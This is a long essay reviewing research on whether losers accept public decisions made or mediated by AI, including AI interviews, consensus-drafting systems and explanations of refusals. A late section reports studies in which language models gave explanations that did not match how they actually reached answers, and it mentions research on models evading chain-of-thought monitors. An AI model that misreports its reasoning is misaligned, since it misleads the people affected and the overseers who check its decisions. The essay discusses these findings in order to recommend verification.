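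Without any warning, the conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The claim about training data reduced this effect to 0.93 points, a cut of 23 per cent, and the claim that also mentioned Altman reduced it to 0.86, a cut of 28 per cent. A warning that AI systems may be biased, with no direction specified, made no difference.

That last result suggests that people care less about bias in general than about bias against them. In Choi and Chao's experiment, a reminder that algorithms can copy managers' biases may have halved AI's advantage in perceived fairness. A warning that AI is biased against the reader's own side might reduce that advantage more. But DiGiuseppe and Robison measured persuasion, and none of their participants had lost a decision. Their question closest to government was whether politicians should use AI to gather information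 about policy. Support fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who had read the stronger warning.

### Developer, agency or party

If a city buys a model from a private company, residents could judge the resulting budget by what they think of the company, the city department that runs the system, or the party that introduced it. The evidence on whether opinions of the developer matter is mixed. Participants in the 2025 slant study saw anonymous answers, so the lean they perceived must have come from the text rather than the brand. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, adding Altman's political ties to the warning increased its effect by only 0.07 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The claim about training data may already have had most of the effect that such a warning could have.

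None of these experiments varied which agency used the model or which party had backed it. Researchers could do so fairly simply by describing the same budget system to everyone, changing only the company, the department and the party, and then telling half the participants that their projects had lost. The research on rival-group authorities implies that losers would react worse if the other party had chosen the system. Altman's case also shows how easily such associations can change, since DiGiuseppe and Robison could truthfully present him as an ally of either party. An AI system might therefore start out trusted by supporters of both parties and lose that trust once one side's leaders adopt or attack it. Most people who received no warning in the Altman experiment did not yet have strong opinions about the political bias of language models, so party leaders could still strongly influence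 what they think.

### Better service and less control

Trust in a government can also rise because it uses AI well. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with a factorial survey, a design in which participants read scenarios whose details vary at random. In the United Kingdom, 1,198 people each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of risk in bail decisions. Some scenarios described how officials currently did the work. Others described AI doing routine parts of it and stressed the benefits. The remaining ones kept the benefits but added one of three risks:

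- **Dependency:** the state loses the human expertise it would need to do without AI.
- **Contestability:** people may be unable to challenge the system's decisions fully.
- **Assessability:** nobody can easily see how the system reaches its decisions.

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised agreement that people were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50. When a scenario mentioned one of the risks, agreement rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level in the scenarios with human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

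Wuttke and his co-authors describe a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency build support for AI, governments use more of it, and the public then notices what it has given up. If so, trust based on faster service would do little to help losers accept the outcome, because it would disappear just as they began to ask how the system had decided.

The experiment supports only part of that story. It compared people who read different scenarios on the same day, and it did not follow anyone over time. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a scenario about faster service would almost certainly raise the score. The three risks also had nearly identical effects, which suggests that people may have been reacting to bad news in general. Human officials can be opaque and hard to challenge too, but no scenario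 described them that way. Nobody in the scenarios lost a benefit claim or anything else, so the results only cover trust in the system before anyone loses.

### Support before anyone has lost

Surveys that ask whether AI should govern have the same limitation. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, in 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries about AI and democracy, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The participants were internet users from a paid survey panel, and two thirds were under 35, so the figure is not an estimate of world opinion.

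Even among these participants, only 3.7 per cent most wanted AI to make their community's decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent most wanted AI to help them understand the issues and leave the decisions to them. About two thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Their agreement that a machine could outperform politicians may reflect their view of politicians more than their view of AI.

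People express this kind of support before they know the result. A resident who favours an AI budget probably expects it to fund sensible projects, and she thinks her crossing is one. When the system rejects it, she has to give up one of those beliefs, and the one about the AI system is easier to drop. Chugunova and Luhan's participants mostly chose an algorithm to divide their earnings, yet afterwards they were slightly more satisfied with human decisions. The Indonesian candidates who had been surest of winning lost the most trust. If voters react similarly, the keenest supporters of government by AI could be among the angriest when they lose, at least if they support it because they expect to win.

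Someone who favours AI because she thinks it applies the same rule to everyone might keep that view after losing. A survey taken beforehand can't distinguish her from someone who expects to benefit. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after the decision, as Kuipers did with his candidates, and analyse the losers separately.

### Who can concede to an algorithm

The losing candidate in an election can speak for the losing side. When an AI makes a budget, projects lose but no candidate does, so if the city's system turns down the crossing and the market roof, there won't automatically be a defeated politician to tell people in the east that they lost fairly.

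The AI system cannot fill this role, however well it writes. A concession is credible because it comes from someone who wanted the other result and had a reason to complain. A message from the system, or from the city officials who run it, can at best explain the decision, because it comes from the decision-maker, whose fairness is in question.

The more promising candidates are the east's own councillor, the parents who proposed the crossing or the traders who backed the market roof. The messenger might not need to hold office. The second Norwegian experiment varied whether the messenger was a political leader or a local newspaper, and fairness ratings hardly differed. If this carries over to AI, a trusted local organisation could be as effective a messenger as a politician, although the experiment may have missed a difference because participants had no particular attachment to either messenger.

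It is harder to work out what such a person could honestly say. The generic concession reminded losers that they lived in a democracy, where people sometimes lose. That fits an AI-made decision only if residents or their representatives chose the system and can replace it. The specific concession assured losers that both sides had been able to defend their positions. The councillor can say this about a council debate because she took part in it. To say it about an algorithm, she would have to know what information it used, how it weighed the east's proposals and whether it followed the same rule in every district. Party witnesses in an Indonesian village can watch the votes being counted, and the councillor would need a comparable way to check the budget. Otherwise she would be vouching for a process she had not checked.

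Local leaders could also endorse the selection rule before anyone knows which projects will win. If spokespeople for all five districts examined and endorsed it in advance, each would find it awkward to call the rule rigged afterwards. Politicians who attack a voting system in the months before an election do the opposite. Endorsing the rule early would be easiest where every district has a fair chance of winning something. A councillor from a persistent minority who concedes every year will eventually face a rival who promises to stop conceding, and her supporters may reasonably prefer the rival.

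## Giving losers a voice through AI interviews and moderated discussion

Public hearings and citizens' assemblies give a voice to only a few people at a time. Fulay and colleagues point out that an assembly often has room for just 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI systems can hold many interviews and moderate many discussions at once, so a city could offer everyone in the eastern district a hearing before it set the budget. This would win the losers' consent only if they believed that somebody had listened.

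### Why losers doubt that anyone listened

Shortly after the 2010 local elections, a suburban Swedish council proposed to save money by reorganising its schools, which would have affected nearly 700 children. Parents started a petition, and after months of protest the council spared some of the schools. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, surveyed 214 of the protesters before and after this compromise. Beforehand, 95 per cent disliked the plan. Afterwards, 47 per cent were satisfied.

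All of these parents had dealt with the same politicians over the same plan. The survey asked how far the politicians had found out what citizens wanted, explained their policy and tried to accommodate people. Satisfied parents gave ratings 1.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than dissatisfied parents did, even after the researchers adjusted for each parent's earlier rating. Some of this difference may exist because feeling heard made parents like the compromise better. The survey also didn't record whose schools had survived, so satisfaction is only a rough guide to who had won.

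The researchers found the same bias in an experiment, even when the politicians had plainly listened. They told 975 Swedish adults about a plan to let more immigrants stay permanently. Some read that politicians had decided with hardly any public debate, and others read that politicians had closely followed a long debate and frequent opinion polls. In both groups, people who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than people who didn't.

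Listening still raised willingness to comply by 1.2 points out of ten, compared with 3.1 for getting one's way. The 1.2-point effect is 0.12 of the scale, about three times the average effect of procedure in the 27 earlier Swedish comparisons, but here listening was compared with a decision made with almost no debate. Learning that politicians had followed the majority's wishes made no difference once Esaiasson and colleagues accounted for whether participants had personally won. Telling the eastern residents that most of the city wanted something else would probably not console them much.

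An AI interviewer can guarantee that a resident gets to speak, but she may still doubt that anyone on the council heard her.

### From an interview to a map

The system that Fulay and colleagues built tries to deal with this doubt by letting participants see and hear what everyone else said. It works as follows:

1. Each participant talks aloud with an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes, first about their life and job and then about three policy topics. The interviewer works through a fixed list of questions and improvises follow-ups, for example to get a specific memory instead of a general opinion.
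2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the passages in each transcript that describe relevant personal experience. It also predicts how strongly the person would support each proposal, from 0 to 100.
3. About a week later, participants vote on a proposal and explain their vote.
4. They then see a map with a small cartoon figure for each person interviewed. Figures further to the right have higher predicted support, and figures higher up have described more relevant experience. Participants who gave an interview can find themselves on the map and object if the prediction is wrong.
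5. They open at least three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support. They hear recordings in the person's own voice, and guess how that person would vote.
6. They see the decision, and the process starts again with the next proposal.

The predictions put people on the correct side of a proposal 82 per cent of the time. Participants cared more about the recordings. One said that hearing people's voices "made them seem like actual real people behind opinions".

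Most research on voice examines whether losers feel better once an authority has heard them. The map also lets losers hear the people who outvoted them. On average, participants opened four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

### Being heard and being willing to comply

The experiment tested the interview and the map separately. Of the 181 participants, 42 had both, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the map and 47 had neither. All of them lost, as noted at the start, and the effects of the map given there apply only to people who had not given an interview. Adding up the published estimates gives the position of each group compared with the people who had neither:

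| Difference in standard deviations | Map only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The interview made people feel heard. Its effect was even clearer on the statement "I felt heard during this process". The interview raised agreement with it by two points on what was probably a seven-point scale, and the map by only a tenth of a point. Another statement in the same measure, about whether the proposals reflected people's own opinions and experiences, fitted poorly with the rest, so the 0.51 may understate the interview's effect.

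Yet the interview did not clearly make people more trusting or more willing to abide by the decisions. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that AI interviews will produce consent, because it suggests people can feel listened to without becoming much more willing to go along with the result. The interview did raise how much people thought they had learned about the topics, although the interviewer gave them no information.

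The map's effect on willingness to abide is also weaker than it first appears. If the map did nothing, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about six times in a hundred. The measure combined five statements. The map raised agreement by 0.60 to 0.88 points with four of them, which were about abiding by the decisions, respecting them and seeing them as legitimate. The fifth, about still adhering to decisions one disagrees with, comes closest to losers' consent. The map raised agreement with it by 0.14 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6.

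Interviewing only some residents could create a new grievance. One participant who had voted but not given an interview felt at a disadvantage to those who had, because being able to speak "gave meat to their vote". If the city interviewed only a sample of the eastern residents, the others might feel less heard than if it had interviewed nobody.

### Did the interview make losing worse?

The map raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not given an interview, but by only 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when the decisions went against them. This is plausible and resembles the finding that Indonesian candidates who had rated their chances highly lost the most trust after a defeat.

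However, disappointment doesn't explain all of the results. People who gave an interview and saw no map had invested just as much and lost just as often, so they should have trusted the process less than people who did neither. If anything, they trusted it slightly more. The interview also reduced the map's effect on how much people thought they had learned, from 0.93 to 0.21. Disappointment doesn't obviously explain that either, though a disgruntled person might well deny having learned anything. Another possibility is that the interview and the map partly serve the same purpose, since someone who has spent 45 minutes thinking about the minimum wage has less to gain from hearing other people talk about it.

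The map may also have reminded interviewees how uncertain their influence was. They could find their own figure but couldn't tell whether anyone had opened it, and some doubted that anyone had. Showing interviewees how often others had listened to their recording might help, but the researchers worry that this would encourage people to perform for an audience.

All of these explanations are uncertain, because the estimate of −0.53 for the combination is imprecise, with an interval from −0.95 to −0.11. The team also invited earlier interviewees back for one group but recruited new people for the other two, so part of any difference could come from the kind of person who returns a week later.

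### A staged defeat

To make sure everyone lost, the team chose each participant's result and then filled the map to match. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, and opponents saw one that averaged 63. The people and recordings were real, but the selection was not representative. Some participants suspected that the vote percentages were invented, and one decided the profiles were genuine only after hearing their own voice among them.

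A city could not honestly select its crowd this way, and an honest map would sometimes make losing harder to accept. Suppose an AI system rejected the eastern crossing because of its cost, although most residents supported it. The map would show the losers that they had been in the majority. Even after a fair vote, if the result was narrow, about half the figures on the map would agree with the losers.

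The comparison group, which had neither the interview nor the map, voted and saw only the verdict, with no evidence that the other participants existed. One person in this group said a percentage would have made the result more believable. Publishing the vote count might therefore achieve much of what the map did, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the voices.

The study also has more ordinary limits. The participants were Americans paid $10 an hour, and none of the policies took effect, so nobody had anything to comply with. The published intervals are 90 per cent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones. At 95 per cent, the intervals for the map's effects on willingness to abide and on feeling heard would both include zero.

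### Ten days of discussion

Fulay's participants heard recordings of one another but never talked to each other. In *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, Billen and Bernhard-Rump describe a simulated citizens' assembly in which 1,552 people in Germany held online discussions about either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol for ten days, then decided by majority vote. These participants had far longer to talk than the Swedish school classes, which debated for about twenty minutes.

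The organisers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the platform. In one, AI suggested opposing views for people to respond to. In another, it picked out comments that contributed most to a good discussion. Two further versions had the same features but made their selections at random, and the fifth had no extra features. The random versions help to separate the effect of AI's selections from the effect of the features themselves, because any prompt to answer a stranger might enliven a discussion.

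Winners accepted the decision more than losers did, but the gap was narrower among people who saw the discussion as an exchange of diverse views. The version that suggested opposing views tended to make discussions seem more diverse than most other versions did. Billen and Bernhard-Rump describe the overall effects as modest.

The organisers could assign people to a platform, but not to a belief that the discussion was diverse, so this link has the same weakness as arrow B in the Swedish model. Losers who accept defeat more easily may remember the discussion more favourably. Even if the belief matters, the AI feature helps losers only by changing that belief, so its effect on acceptance is probably very small. A narrower gap between winners and losers could also mean less satisfied winners rather than more accepting losers.

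The result is still useful because it links acceptance to exposure to opposing views, which a platform can provide without persuading anyone to agree.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

Other systems do aim for agreement. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in October 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

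In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these opinions to draft many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best. Members then privately ranked a few of these statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to write new versions, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes.

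Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and their groups had no round of critiques. Members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one in roughly two thirds of cases. To check that they didn't just like whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques, and groups ranked these lower.

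The critique gives people in the minority a voice with a visible result, because they can compare the wording before and after. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views more than their share. This may be because people in the minority had more to object to. But outside judges saw no difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view.

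These experiments measured whether people endorsed a paragraph, and nobody had to accept a decision they opposed. All five districts in the invented city could endorse a statement that children's safety should come first and that every district deserves its share. The city would still have to choose between the eastern crossing and a playground in the west, and the residents who lost would be no more obliged to accept that choice than if they had never endorsed the statement. They might even be angrier if they had taken the statement as a promise.

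The 2024 system used Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old. A current model would probably write better statements, but they wouldn't settle who gets the crossing.

### The people who still disagree

Groups that used the Habermas Machine were less divided afterwards, and support for the majority's position rose. The minority may have heard good arguments, or it may have given in to pressure. Only good arguments give people a reason to accept the result once the pressure is gone.

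A small pilot in Delft suggests that searching for common ground can pull people towards their group's initial leaning. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students discuss two Dutch climate policies in groups of four. In one session, an AI system summarised the discussion every few minutes and looked for agreement. In the other, it argued from the point of view of a type of person missing from the group, based on a survey of over 12,000 people. More students moved towards their group's initial leaning when the AI looked for agreement. When it raised missing views, more students kept their original positions, but no more of them moved away from the group. With only four groups, the pilot justifies a larger study but doesn't support firm conclusions.

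*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's voting rule is also a concern because it is inherently majoritarian. Suppose three members of a group of five prefer every draft that supports votes at 16 over every draft that opposes them. The rule must then choose a supporting draft, even if the other two members would find almost anything else more tolerable. This is consistent with the finding that revised statements gave the minority extra weight, because that finding is an average over many groups, most of which may have had good compromises to choose from. It doesn't guarantee that the minority in any particular group will get extra weight. The 2026 paper proposes a guarantee that minorities can avoid the statements they most disagree with, which is similar to the right to block that Dong and colleagues worked out.

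The designers could adopt such a rule without retraining the language models. Tessler and colleagues say that anyone can inspect and adjust the voting rule, and an earlier version of the system was tested with a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member. It is harder to check whether the second model predicts everyone's rankings equally well. If it misjudged people with unusual opinions more often, they would lose influence before any votes were counted, and the voting rule couldn't restore it.

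*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) generalizes from criticism of the Habermas Machine to argue that endorsement alone is a poor measure of good deliberation. Participants also need to be able to trace, contest and change how the system has represented them. This is most useful to people who still disagree, since they can't take comfort in the final statement.

AI can also speak up for a dissenter during the discussion, but the effect depends on whether it makes its own arguments or passes on the dissenter's. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea. Each group worked on two company decisions and had three members in senior roles who agreed with one another and one in a junior role who disagreed. In some groups, an AI system posted its own arguments against the emerging consensus,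 and the juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied than those in groups without AI. In other groups, the junior could send the system a private message, which it rephrased and posted. This increased juniors' participation, but they were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up.

The seniors tended to dismiss whatever the AI posted. This did little harm to the junior when the AI was making its own argument, but when it was relaying the junior's view, the junior saw the group ignore that view. A longer paper on this approach, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), reports that juniors felt less ownership of messages the system had reworded. It also reports that when the group didn't respond to the AI's counterarguments, juniors felt there was less room for their own concerns.

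Neither paper measured whether the juniors accepted the decisions. But if this pattern holds in politics, a city should be wary of sending the council an AI summary of what the east had said and treating that as a hearing. Some of Fulay's participants shared this worry, one fearing that the AI might "change my words". Playing people's own recordings avoids the problem, but a council can ignore them just as easily.

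### Who would take part

People who have tried these systems tend to like them, but people who only read about them are warier. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025 about tasks in running a public discussion, such as choosing the participants or summarising what they say. Each person read about six tasks, three done by humans and three by AI. When AI did the task, respondents were less willing to join the discussion, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected its quality to be lower, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). These gaps are small, but with this many answers they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

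Respondents were most reluctant to have AI summarise contributions, organise arguments and combine opinions, the tasks where it is supposed to be most useful. These tasks make up most of what the Habermas Machine does and much of what Fulay's map depends on. Respondents minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking, so their objection doesn't seem to be about accuracy alone. They may feel that working out what people mean is a job for a person, or fear that a summary will leave them out.

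Part of the conflict with the favourable results comes from who took part in each study. The people who rated the Habermas Machine had used it, and experience may well reduce the reluctance. But they had also signed up for online research, and Fulay's participants had to agree in advance to share recordings of their voices with strangers, which excluded anyone who strongly objected to doing so. The German survey measured what people thought before deciding whether to join, which is when a city would have to persuade them. However, its respondents could say they would take part without having to follow through.

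The gap came from people who were sceptical of AI. Those who saw large benefits in AI, saw few risks or thought of it as somewhat human were about equally willing to join either kind of discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that attitudes to AI could create a new divide in participation that doesn't follow the familiar ones of income and education.

Such a divide would matter most after a defeat. A sceptic who stays away from an AI-run consultation and then loses has not spoken or heard the other side, and already distrusts the process that produced the result. If sceptics are more common in one district, that district's wishes will also be under-represented, and its residents will lose more often. The city could offer a human interviewer to anyone who asked for one, though none of these experiments tested that. It would cost more than using only AI, but far less than having humans interview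 everyone if most people were content to talk to the AI.

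## Explaining the decision to those who lost

However a city consults its residents, it can explain the result to those who lost in two ways, both of which are called "transparency". It can publish how its system works, including the data, the formula and perhaps the code, or it can give the losers reasons for this particular result. A mother in the eastern district could read the whole formula and still not know why the crossing lost, because she would also need the figures for every other project, but she could understand a clear reason without ever seeing the formula.

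### One refusal in five forms

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much reasons help when a public authority turns someone down. One of their cases was Ms L, who works from home and wants a bilingual daycare place within walking distance for her three-year-old daughter. She applies to three centres and receives a refusal. Participants read one of five versions, paraphrased here:

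| Type of reason | Letter to Ms L |
|---|---|
| None | We are sorry, but we have no bilingual daycare place for your child. |
| Empty reference | The same, and: We allocate places under the regulations that apply. |
| Abstract rule | The same refusal, and: We allocate places according to the room at the chosen centres, so that children have care near home from the date their parents need it. |
| Cause | The refusal and the abstract rule, and: You have no offer because the centres you chose are full. |
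| Counterfactual | The refusal and the abstract rule, and: Had you chosen centres further from home, you could have had an offer. |

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. An explanation that only refers to the regulations contains almost no information, since an authority has to follow them anyway.

The 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each read three refusals, all giving the same type of reason. One was Ms L's, and the other two rejected an Afghan refugee's request to move to a reception centre near his sister and a student's application for a master's degree in psychology. About half read letters signed by an official called Meyer, while the rest read that the decision was fully automatic. Everyone rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the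 applicant, on scales from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two answers.

The table shows how much each type of reason raised that average compared with giving no reason. The last column shows the human-AI fairness gap that remained, calculated from their estimates.

| Type of reason | Human decision | Automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reference | +0.39 | +0.30 | 0.68 |
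| Abstract rule | +0.34 | +0.48 | 0.44 |
| Cause | +0.82 | +1.22 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 | 0.21 |

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings for both kinds of decision, but more for automated ones, which closed about two thirds of the gap. The type of letter could matter more than who had decided. On these estimates, people rated an automated refusal that gave the cause 0.64 points fairer than an official's refusal without a reason, and 0.24 points fairer than an official's refusal with the empty reference. Even the best-rated refusal, in which an official gave the cause, averaged only about 4, the middle of the scale.

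How far the gap closed depended on the case. With individual reasons, it almost disappeared for the university application (0.06 and 0.08 points). In the refugee case it was about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. For daycare it fell from 0.63 to 0.26 with the cause and 0.36 with the counterfactual, and those remaining gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

More information didn't always help. In the university case, the abstract rule raised fairness ratings by only 0.17 points, while the empty reference raised them by 0.51. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have been too long. The rule may also have made the refusal look like a mistake, because the student's grade of 1.90 was better than the cut-off of 2.10 (in Germany, lower grades are better). Only participants who read an individual reason learned that she had 8 credits in biological psychology instead of the required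 10.

In the daycare case, the counterfactual explanation scored 0.40 points lower than the causal one, perhaps because it sounded like criticism of Ms L for wanting a centre near her home. In the refugee case it scored at least as high, although the man couldn't use it as advice. The explanation was that he could have moved to Hamburg if his wife or child, rather than his sister, had lived there. People therefore don't seem to value counterfactual explanations only as advice for next time.

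Automated decisions benefited most from being explained with individual reasons, but Henning and Langenbach note that some legal systems, including Germany's, make exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated.

### An experiment in which transparency made no difference

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, reached a much less encouraging result. They asked 929 German adults to imagine an AI system allocating tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. The researchers told participants that they were in a group with 40 others, and a simulated waiting screen made this seem real. For each allocation, participants entered their preferences and then saw one of three things:

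- a blank screen
- a short list of the factors the system had considered
- a long technical account, with a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of what the other participants wanted

Participants then learned from a separate notice whether they had got what they asked for. Each won in two of the four cases and lost in the other two.

Whether people got the option they preferred was the strongest predictor of every response. Getting it raised acceptance by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.83 and the perceived fairness of the result by 1.44. The effect on acceptance was 0.17 of the scale's range, about half the average in the Swedish experiments.

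The study found no such effect for the level of transparency. The acceptance ratings were about 300 times as likely if transparency made no difference as if it made one. That number is only a rough guide, because it depends on how large an effect the analysis allows for in advance, and the team used their software's default settings. They also don't estimate the overall size of the transparency effect, so there could still be a small one. They had expected explanations to matter more to losers than to winners, but found evidence against that as well.

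### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different things. Esch and colleagues explained how the system decided before participants knew the result, but gave those who lost no reason for the outcome. Someone who asked for one garden and got another never learned what had counted against her. The researchers acknowledge that they tested information about how a decision was made, not why. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, telling people what had counted against them had the largest effects.

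But this can't be the whole explanation. The short list of factors was close to an abstract rule, and in the other experiment an abstract rule raised the fairness of automated decisions by 0.48 points. One difference is that the 929 participants had just answered questions about the same factors. In the workplace case, for example, they gave their preferred task, experience and preferred way of working, and then read that the system had considered those three things, so they can't have learned much from the list.

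Who loses may also matter. Henning and Langenbach's participants judged a stranger's refusal, and a full daycare centre is easier to accept as a reason when the child is someone else's. Parents rated the daycare refusals 0.15 points lower than other people did, which suggests that a personal connection makes people less forgiving. The paper doesn't report whether reasons also helped less with parents. In the other experiment, participants imagined that they had lost themselves.

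Esch and colleagues found that transparency affected neither acceptance nor perceived procedural fairness, so the difference between fairness and acceptance does not explain why the studies conflict. Henning and Langenbach did not ask whether people would accept the refusal, which limits what a city can learn from their favourable result. Stating the cause of an automated decision raised its fairness rating by 1.22 points, or 0.20 of the scale. If fairness and acceptance are linked as closely as in the first Swedish experiment, acceptance would rise by about 0.08 of the scale, a fifth of the effect of winning.

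A better test would give individual reasons to people who had really lost something, and then see whether they complied.

### When the reason is other people

The refugee and the student lost because a rule did not fit their circumstances, whereas the eastern residents lost because other people's projects were chosen over the crossing. None of the residents could have won it by filling in their form differently. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether their findings extend to contested decisions that need discretion, and a city budget is one of those.

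Suppose the last choice was between the crossing and a western cycle path at the same price. The system scores each project out of 100 for popularity and out of 100 for need. Popularity counts for 80 per cent of the total and need for 20.

| Project | Popularity | Need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle path (west) | 70 | 40 | 64 |
| Crossing (east) | 50 | 80 | 56 |

If w is the weight on need, the cycle path scores 70 − 30w and the crossing scores 50 + 30w, so the crossing wins when w is more than one third. The city set the weight at 20 per cent, and the crossing would have won at 34 per cent. This gives the crossing's supporters a counterfactual explanation for their loss, but it concerns the city's priorities rather than anything they did.

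A useful explanation to the eastern residents would contain:

- **The objective:** to fund the projects with the highest total scores that fit the budget.
- **The weights:** 80 per cent for popularity and 20 for need, with the name of whoever chose them.
- **The rejected options:** the crossing and the market roof, with their scores and how far they fell short.
- **Who gained:** cyclists in the west, who got the money that would have paid for the crossing.

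For a persistent minority, the explanation should also include what each district has received in previous years, because a reason that seems fair after one loss may seem less fair after several.

The city could choose which counterfactual to offer. With the weights unchanged, the crossing would also have won with a popularity score above 60, so the city could truthfully write that it needed more support from residents. That explanation places responsibility on the losers rather than on the city, as the equally true statement about weights does. Henning and Langenbach mention this problem for automated decisions in general, where several counterfactuals are often true and someone has to select one.

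Neither experiment tested an explanation of this kind, and it might make losers angrier. They would learn from it who gained from their loss, and losers in the Spanish budget simulation were less satisfied with a transparent algorithm than with an opaque one. They would also have something specific to oppose. A parent who thinks children's safety should count for more than a fifth, for example, could challenge that weight. A council that only wanted to avoid complaints might do better with a vague letter. But whether residents ought to accept the budget depends partly on how the city weighed their needs, which they couldn't learn from a vague letter.

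### Whether the explanation is true

In the experiments, the researchers invented the decisions and the reasons, so the reasons were true by definition. A city would have to make sure that the reasons it gives are true. With a scoring rule like the one above, anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation. If a language model reads the proposals and picks the winners, there may be no such rule to check, and the reasons it writes afterwards may not match how it chose.

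In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a simple case of a model misdescribing how it reached an answer. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing, although it had learned to add in a different way.

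Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this isn't a full record either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. A budget system could similarly choose a proposal because it was well written, then justify the choice by cost and need.

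Written reasoning appears to be more reliable when a model can't do the task without it, as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Fitting eleven projects into a budget may be hard enough that a model needs to reason in writing. But a letter to residents comes afterwards and doesn't have to match that reasoning.

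The models in these studies are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A city can test its own system by changing one detail and running it again. If the letter gives low popularity as the reason, raising the crossing's popularity should eventually make it win. If the same crossing wins with the same scores when it is moved to the west, location affected the decision and the letter left it out. Each test may need several runs, because language models can give different answers to the same question. It would be safer to choose the projects by a published rule and use the language model only to write the letter, since staff could then check every figure in it against the calculation.

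Residents' reactions cannot replace such tests, because even the empty reference to regulations raised fairness ratings. A fluent but false reason about someone's own case might raise them further. MacCoun's warning about staged hearings applies here too. The difference is that a language model can write a personal letter to everyone who lost for almost nothing.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

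Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the law's third annex. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She requests the explanation from the organisation that used the system, which for a public decision would normally be the authority, not the developer.

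The article does not specify what form the explanation must take. Under Recital 171 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Merely citing regulations would hardly do that. It is less clear whether stating an abstract rule would be enough, or whether the authority must also say what caused the decision in the person's own case.

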